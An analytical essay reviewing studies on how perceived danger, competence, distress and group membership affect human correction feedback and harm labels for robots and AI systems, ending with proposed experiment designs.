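In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could grab the arm and guide it at any time. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded. The robot actually followed a script, and everyone received the maximum payment.

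The researchers varied the robot's competence and how easy its motion was to read. Left alone, the competent robot would have succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts and the incompetent one in 25 per cent. Its arm exaggerated its motion to reveal the target early, took a short, direct path, or misled the viewer by first heading for the wrong place. Ten people took part in each of the six combinations.

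The team expected people to distrust the incompetent robot and correct it too often, but the opposite happened.

| Type of error | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failing attempts that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successful attempts that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

People also waited longer to correct the incompetent robot. When its motion was easy to read, it had an average of 4 per cent of its path left by the time they stepped in, compared with 16 per cent for the competent robot. Readable motion did not significantly help people decide more accurately whether to step in. Wang and colleagues suggest that people gave the incompetent robot the benefit of the doubt and held the competent one to a higher standard.

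These errors matter for methods such as Korkmaz and Bıyık's, which treat inaction as a sign that the robot is doing well. Based on the rates in the table, about a quarter of the attempts that people left alone were failures when the robot was incompetent, compared with about 1 per cent when it was competent. The paper gives these shares as 4.1 and 7.1 per cent, which doesn't fit its other figures, and advises developers to be more wary of inaction when a robot is competent. The rates in the table instead support being more wary of inaction when a robot is incompetent.

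The experiment did not vary danger. Every participant used the same arm, which yielded when pushed, and an experimenter stayed within reach of an emergency stop. The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of expectations from the effect of workload, because the incompetent robot needed 48 corrections and the competent one 16. Tired people might miss more mistakes, but participants missed more in the first half of the session than in the second, which makes fatigue a less likely explanation.

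Skill can also affect when people step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices relied on obvious signs, such as a robot stopping or getting stuck near a wall. One participant deliberately gave the robot time to solve the problem. The eight people in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study already knew how to operate robots remotely, yet each of them also tended to step in after progress had stalled. A late correction therefore does not by itself show that a teacher was afraid to touch the robot.

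### Robots that look dangerous

People sometimes stop a robot that would have been fine. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) models a supervisor who steps in when a robot seems about to hit an obstacle. The supervisor judges how sharply the robot can turn and adds a safety margin, so they may stop a robot that was going to turn in time. The researchers used earlier interventions to estimate when supervisors would step in, and made the robots turn before that point. This led to significantly fewer needless interventions than an ordinary safety controller (p = 0.033). The result supports the prediction that perceived danger causes early stops, but only the robots were at risk.

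Studies of danger to the person have mostly measured how people feel. For *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025) had 21 people watch a four-legged robot carry a screwdriver towards them and drop it about a metre away. Participants rated the danger at 2.37 on a six-point scale when the robot walked at 2 m/s and 2.09 at 0.5 m/s. The difference was statistically significant but small, probably because the researchers had explained the safety measures beforehand.

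Other studies found little or no effect of speed. In *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023), first-time users screwed nuts onto bolts while an arm removed blocks from the same table. The arm's speed did not significantly change their comfort, but sharing the workspace did. *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) found that neither speed nor distance affected workload, but a robot that slowed down to avoid someone seemed more hesitant, weaker and rougher. Teachers rating motions for training might therefore mark down the cautious ones, and the robot could learn to be less careful.

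*Integrating Perceptions* (2025) found that people who worked with a robot generally tolerated it at closer range than bystanders did, and that repeated exposure barely changed how safe either group felt. This complicates asking teachers to judge the same motion beside the arm and from behind a barrier, because moving behind the barrier removes the danger but may also turn a participant into a bystander.

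None of these experiments measured how perceived danger to a teacher changed their teaching. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) examined 20 studies of people teaching robots and collected results on trust, workload, preferences, interaction quality and performance, but not on danger. The review was not meant to be comprehensive.

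Molan and colleagues point out that it is difficult to vary perceived danger while keeping everybody safe. Simulation is an obvious alternative, but it may remove the fear that the experiment is supposed to measure. People perceive less risk in a driving simulator than on a real road, according to research cited in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021). *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) found no significant difference in performance or trust between virtual and real robots, but participants described different strategies in the two settings.

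### Test drivers who wait to take over

Testing self-driving cars can create a conflict between a driver's safety and the data they produce. The Drive's *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever* describes Project Rodeo, a team of Tesla test drivers trained to push the company's driver-assistance software to its limits. In October 2024, Business Insider reported allegations that some of these drivers were told to delay taking over so that Tesla could gather more data.

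If a car is driving at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian 50 m away, a driver who needs one second to react travels 14 m before braking and about another 14 m while braking hard. The driver can wait at most 1.6 seconds and still stop in time. Waiting lets engineers find out whether the software would have braked during those 1.6 seconds, but it leaves no margin for a wet road or a slower reaction, and the pedestrian shares that risk without having agreed to it.

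The instruction to wait would also change what the feedback means, because it makes drivers take over too late, whereas fear might make them take over too early. A learner that treats every second without a takeover as approval would learn that driving straight at a pedestrian is acceptable for another 1.6 seconds. As with a robot arm, engineers could let the driver take over early and simulate the rest of the scene.

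In later reporting, Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former Tesla data labelers. Two described clips in which drivers took over at the last second because the software had failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. It is unclear from the reporting whether the drivers waited on purpose or noticed the problem late. Reuters did not see the clips, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions.

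Reuters also cites research in which motorists often avoided driver assistance in complicated traffic because it felt unsafe. According to Tesla's own data, people use its software mostly on highways. This looks like selective non-response caused by perceived risk, with the software getting the fewest corrections where it may need them most. But drivers may also prefer to use it on highways because it saves them the most effort on long, monotonous journeys.

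*Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites studies in which drivers' emotions, mental workload and speed influenced how quickly and how well they took control from the automated system. These findings make it more plausible that fear affects when a person teaching a robot intervenes, although drivers usually take over in response to a request from the car, not to teach it.

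### Distress and the quality of labels

In *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), people who rated toxic comments said that distress reduced how long they were willing to work. Mixing in positive comments relieved some of the strain. The shorter hours fit the prediction of selective non-response, but the raters' accounts don't show how many labels the project lost or whether the remaining ones were less accurate.

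In the same project, a change in the material could easily look like a change in the labeler. Batches with more toxic comments lacked qualities such as reasoning and compassion, which raters were also supposed to identify. Someone comparing a rater's labels from two weeks might conclude that the rater had become more cynical, when in fact the comments had become worse.

*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes choosing who labels each item partly by their mood and fatigue. It cites research in which fatigue lowered annotators' performance. But it assumes that each extra point of mood on a ten-point scale raises accuracy by 6 per cent, so its simulation can't confirm that effect. Using such a system for harmful content could be unfair, because whoever seemed happiest might keep getting the distressing items until their mood fell.

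The HateBuffer experiment can't show whether distress affects accuracy, because its milder wording did not improve people's mood. To test the link, researchers need to make one group feel worse than another and then have both groups label the same items.

Finding out whether thresholds change over months would require following the same people. TaskUs surveyed its moderators' well-being for more than a year, and a company that runs such surveys could compare them with regular audits of each person's decisions. It should also record why people leave. Former Tesla labelers blamed high turnover on monotonous work and low pay, not distress. If people leave out of boredom, those who remain won't necessarily be less sensitive to harm.

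Ethics rules can make this research harder. Al Emadi and Zaghouani (2024), in *Emotional Toll and Coping Strategies*, wanted to study how hate speech affects the people who label it, but they lacked ethics approval for in-depth interviews, so they relied on existing literature. Their review offers a reasonable argument for protecting labelers but no new evidence on whether distress changes labels.

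### Whose judgement goes missing

It is easier to show that ratings depend on who gives them than to show that risk changes them. For *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind collected 8,360 conversations in which 225 red-teamers attacked a chatbot. When an attack targeted people of a particular gender or ethnicity, members of that group usually judged whether the chatbot had broken the rules. Outsiders also judged some of these conversations for comparison.

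Members found violations of the hate speech rule in 50 per cent of cases and outsiders in 41 per cent, a statistically significant difference. For stereotypes, the figures were 44 and 41 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper's text gives overall rates of 45 per cent for members and 30 per cent for outsiders, but its table gives 39 per cent for outsiders. Neither figure for outsiders fits their rate of 41 per cent on both rules, so the overall gap is probably about 4 percentage points, not the 15 in the text.

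Members more often flagged indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders more often flagged replies in which the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudice. Yet members were not significantly better at provoking hateful or stereotyped output about their own group. If that result holds elsewhere, developers could have outsiders write the attacks and ask members only to judge the output. This would spare members from writing attacks, which distressed many of Kim and colleagues' participants in South Korea.

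Later work confirms that group membership matters, but members do not always see more harm than outsiders. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 Americans to rate posts about eight groups, with ratings split equally between members and outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 per cent of posts, and outsiders called posts toxic more often. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asian people.

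Some of that 27.5 per cent is ordinary disagreement. Each post had only about three raters from each group, so even two panels from the same group would sometimes reach different verdicts. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) also warns that comparing members with outsiders hides differences in how members react to hateful language.

Other experiments found that people were more sensitive to harm aimed at their own side. In *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025), supporters and opponents of vaccination flagged 55.3 per cent of abusive comments about their own side and 49.4 per cent of those about the other. *Just a strange pic* (2025) reports that women and non-White annotators gave AI-generated images higher harm scores. These studies show that changing who rates the material can change the labels, but the direction of the change depends on the group and the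 content.

### The cost of screening people out

A developer who screens out people with trauma symptoms protects those most likely to suffer. But if some of them have symptoms because they experienced the kind of abuse they would be judging, the developer may also lose unusually well-informed ratings.

How much screening changes a panel's ratings depends on whether the people who fail it would have rated differently from those who pass. Suppose half of a panel belongs to a targeted group, and members and outsiders flag hate speech at the rates in *STAR*, 50 and 41 per cent. The panel as a whole flags 45.5 per cent. If screening removes half of the members and the rest still flag 50 per cent, the panel's rate drops only to 44 per cent. But if the excluded members would have flagged 60 per cent and the remaining ones flag 40, it drops to 40.7 per cent. Recruiting more members to replace those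 excluded would restore the original rate in the first case but not in the second.

The studies above compare social groups, not people who pass and fail a health screening, so we can't use them to judge which case is more realistic. Developers could start to find out by asking every applicant to rate a few mild examples before the screening. If those who pass and those who fail give similar ratings, the screening may do little damage to the data, although their ratings of severe material could still differ.

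Until there is better evidence, developers should screen people for symptoms instead of excluding whole groups, and recruit enough members of each group to replace those who are screened out. A possible gain in accuracy doesn't justify assigning work to someone with trauma symptoms if it is likely to make those symptoms worse.

### Pressure to appear neutral

Labels can also change because workers are trying to meet their employer's expectations. For *The hidden health dangers of data labeling in AI development*, Arroyave Bernal (2024) interviewed labelers in Colombia and found that they worried less about their mental health than about staying neutral. One described tweets with pornography and disturbing images, and said the labels would be poor if workers let the message influence them.

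A labeler who hides their disgust to seem neutral might give the same mild rating as one who has become used to the material. The rating alone does not show which happened, but the first labeler may need clearer instructions that their reaction is relevant, while the second may need less exposure.

Quotas could have a similar effect. According to Arroyave Bernal, companies timed these workers' labeling, and the workers had limited breaks because they needed to label as much as possible. Rushed workers may choose the most obvious category even when the material doesn't bother them. Many of the labelers were migrants, and some had to identify xenophobic content, so personal distress, pressure to be neutral and lack of time could all affect the same rating. Arroyave Bernal did not measure how any of these affected accuracy.

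### How to separate risk from other causes

A useful experiment would vary how dangerous a robot arm seems without making it dangerous. Researchers could use a padded, force-limited arm and script its motions so they know which are mistakes. The script should include some correct motions that pass close to the teacher and some mistakes that happen well away.

1. Train everyone until they can reliably identify mistakes on video, so that differences in skill matter less.
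2. Have each person supervise the arm from within its reach and from farther away, in random order. They should use the same handheld stop button in both positions, so that stopping takes the same effort.
3. Randomly vary how many mistakes need correcting, to measure the effect of workload.
4. Pay half of the participants by the hour and half for the robot's successes, to measure the effect of incentives.
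5. Record missed mistakes, needless stops, the timing of each stop and how dangerous the arm seemed.

Fear should cause needless stops mainly when the arm makes a correct motion close to a person standing within reach. A heavy workload should make people miss mistakes wherever the arm is. Pay for success might make people more tolerant of close motions or more eager to correct mistakes, but either effect should appear as a difference between the two payment groups.

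The study would need to be larger than most in this field. Molan and colleagues found an effect of speed on perceived danger of about 0.55 standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect half that size on teaching, researchers would need just over 100 people, even with each person tested in both positions. Detecting whether pay or workload changes the effect would take more people.

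A similar experiment could randomly assign labelers to read either disturbing text or harmless text of equal length and difficulty. Everyone would then label the same mild reference items. A difference between the groups would suggest that distress affects judgement, since both had done the same amount of work. Researchers could also vary whether labelers are paid per item or per hour, and whether they are told to be neutral or to give their own reaction.

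People must be able to skip items or leave with full pay, and researchers should count skipping and leaving as results instead of discarding those participants. One session can't show the effects of months of exposure. To study those effects, a company that already rotates its labelers could randomise who moves to severe material first and give everyone the same reference items before, during and after their turn. This would expose no one to more harmful material than the existing rota does.
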